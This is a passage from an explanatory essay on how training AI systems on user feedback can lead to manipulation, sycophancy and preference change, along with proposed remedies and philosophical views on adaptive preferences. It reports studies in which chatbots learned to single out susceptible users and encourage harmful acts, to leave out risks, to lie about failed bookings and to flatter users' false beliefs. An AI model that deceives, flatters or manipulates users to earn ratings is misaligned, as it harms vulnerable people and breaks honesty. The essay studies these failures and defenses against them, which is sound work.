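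Training can also lead a chatbot to treat susceptible users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but some gave them for encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their background and encourage them, while advising everyone else appropriately. It also did this when the descriptions didn't state that these users were gullible.

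Those users already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the chatbot exploited an existing wish rather than causing preference drift. Another setting came closer to Russell's worry. Users were unsure whether to try something like smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly afterward. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it. But the researchers built the good experience into the setup, which they call unrealistic.

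Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For example, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings instead learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change in the harmful models. No real people took part, so the study shows what this kind of training can teach a model but doesn't measure how often such behavior occurs in products.

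In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude that might distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm.

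Training on ratings doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out the problem, then used the reward model to select among them. The share of harmful answers changed little as they selected harder for high scores.

### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

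Researchers still disagree about how much of chatbots' sycophancy comes from human ratings. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that lightly training a model to optimize a reward will make it agree with false beliefs more often if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The effect disappears if the original model nearly always corrects people, because training then has few agreeing answers to amplify.

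A simplified case shows how a weak bias can grow. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief with probability p, and every agreeing answer earns Δ more reward than every correcting one. After training with strength β, the probability becomes

new p = p × e^(βΔ) / (p × e^(βΔ) + 1 − p)

If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, the formula for choices gives Δ = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. A model that agreed 30 percent of the time would then agree 34 percent of the time with β = 1, 54 percent with β = 5 and 76 percent with β = 10. Raters who lean only slightly toward agreement can therefore produce a model that agrees most of the time.

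The bias in real ratings does seem weak. Researchers at Meta examined three sets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). People more often preferred the more agreeable answer, by 10.6, 8.6 or 1.5 percentage points depending on the set, and in many cases agreement was appropriate. But in one dataset, made up of votes by users of a public website, voters favored agreement by 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim.

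Other evidence suggests that much of the sycophancy exists before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. When the models had learned only from text and example answers, they already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Earlier work had conflicting results. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one study found sycophancy in models that had learned only from text, but a later test of OpenAI's models didn't replicate this.

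These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, since Yang and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained on fixed sets of comparisons, while OpenAI had added live reactions from its own users. Even so, we can't assume that a flattering chatbot learned to flatter from its users' approval.

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of a simulated user just before that user's question, which raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Because a profile records what someone believed or liked earlier, a chatbot that keeps agreeing with it could produce something like lock-in, although the experiment tested only single answers.

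### Planning less far ahead

The simplest remedy is to make the system myopic. In the viewer's case, this removes the incentive to show fights, since the first one always scores worse than a chase. But a myopic system can't learn that a dull first lesson brings rewards later. It can also influence people, as in the clickbait example and the toy model of escalation. Short horizons also didn't prevent the harm in Williams and colleagues' experiments, where conversations lasted only one or two turns.

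A more targeted remedy lets the system plan ahead but does not reward it for gains that come from changing the user. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes two such proposals. One scores content by the preferences users would have had if they had never used the system. The other, called a path-specific objective, excludes any path from an action to reward that runs through a change in preferences.

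In the toy model, the first proposal would stop the escalation, because the system would keep serving content 1 unit above the viewer's original baseline. But the viewer would still get used to it and find it dull, and the score wouldn't reflect their boredom. Both proposals also require an estimate of what someone would have wanted if their life had gone differently. Even without an incentive to change people, a system can still change them by accident.

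### Penalizing unusual changes

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed penalizing recommenders for the preference changes they cause. Their method trains a model on users' past choices to estimate their current preferences and how these respond to recommendations. Developers can then simulate a new recommender before releasing it and compare the changes it would cause with a set of "safe shifts", which are changes they have reason to trust.

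The researchers used two reference points: the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random. They treated the second as a stand-in for natural change. They trained a recommender to maximize the sum of three scores, which rate the items the user picked by the user's current, initial and "natural" preferences. Content that appeals to the user only because the system has changed their preferences scores badly on the last two.

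The test used simulated users who tended to adopt whatever preferences were easiest to satisfy. The table shows the scores when the recommenders could train directly on these users.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

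The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent but kept users much closer to both reference points. Results were similar when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead, as it would have to in practice. Some of the improvement on the last two scores is expected, because the system trained on them. The learned model still ranked the recommenders in the right order, although it overrated the unpenalized one.

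The "natural" baseline is the weak point, because random recommendations influence users too. Ideally, the baseline would come from people who could see everything available and choose freely, but no such people exist. If a third of a platform's videos are violent, a random feed will be about a third violent for everyone, including people who would never have looked for violent videos. Kalra's random feeds in India similarly showed more toxic posts to users who had previously seen few.

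Using initial preferences as the baseline instead would treat every change as suspect. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will penalize some harmless changes. Ashton and Franklin object that the method also penalizes changes people are glad of.

### Asking later, or asking first

Delayed ratings would catch some harms that immediate ones miss. Someone whose chatbot lied about booking a ticket may give it a thumbs-up that day, but not after turning up without one. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations with signs that people had acted against their own values got fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, probably because many of those users had already expressed regret.

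But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs got *more* than average. Asking later doesn't help if the person never notices what happened, or if their new preferences make them approve of it. The viewer with December tastes would endorse the whole year. Asking after a few weeks away from the feed would be a better test if the change came from habituation, because the viewer's old reactions might have returned. Late answers are also scarce, and it is hard to tell which of a thousand videos they reflect.

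Ashton and Franklin would instead ask people about their *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys fight videos but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. People can also want a taste they lack, such as a liking for mushrooms. A recommender could warn users how a recommendation might change them, much as film ratings warn about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

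This would separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones better than any measure of distance. But a useful warning requires predicting how a video will change someone's tastes, and the experiments described earlier show how little anyone knows about that. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a system could influence people's meta-preferences first and then obtain consent legitimately. Franklin and colleagues note that a mild meta-preference, such as a weak wish to like something else, need not override a strong ordinary preference.

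### When a changed preference is an improvement

People often want their preferences to change. Students take courses partly to learn to care about new things, and many people dislike coffee or opera at first. If we replaced the fights in the viewer's example with operas and kept the same numbers, the system would give someone who likes car chases a lasting love of opera after one bad evening. Many people would call that a success, but a rule that blocks the fights based only on the numbers must also block the operas.

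One possible difference is how the change happens. The philosopher Jon Elster made the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes, and so decides they are sour, the standard example of an adaptive preference. Elster finds such a preference suspect because it forms without the fox's awareness, unlike a deliberate effort to change one's own character. Franklin and colleagues cite a similar argument by Ben Colburn, that hidden influences undermine autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the preferences that result. By this standard, learning is an acceptable way for preferences to change, unlike induced addiction.

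A feed that escalates too slowly to notice would fail that test, while an opera course would pass. But the test may be too strict, since people pick up many tastes they value from parents and friends without noticing. Donald Bruckner, another philosopher, argues that adaptive preferences can be worth acting on if the person would endorse them on reflection. This again raises the question of which self does the reflecting.

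People asked in advance about a change may not be able to judge it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, change people in ways they can't imagine beforehand, so they can't compare how life would feel with and without the experience. Paul suggests that they can still choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. That might justify an informed choice to take up opera, but not a change that a system makes without offering a choice. Most changes of taste are also much smaller than the ones Paul has in mind, and a person can usually sample an opera and stop.

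In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew gives weight to a person's past, present and future selves when they disagree. If the January and December selves count equally, ten evenings of chases score 40 and ten of fights score 20, so the system should show chases. If the January self gets less than 37.5 percent of the weight, the system should show fights. Behavior can help estimate how much each self values a video, but it can't determine how much weight each self should get.
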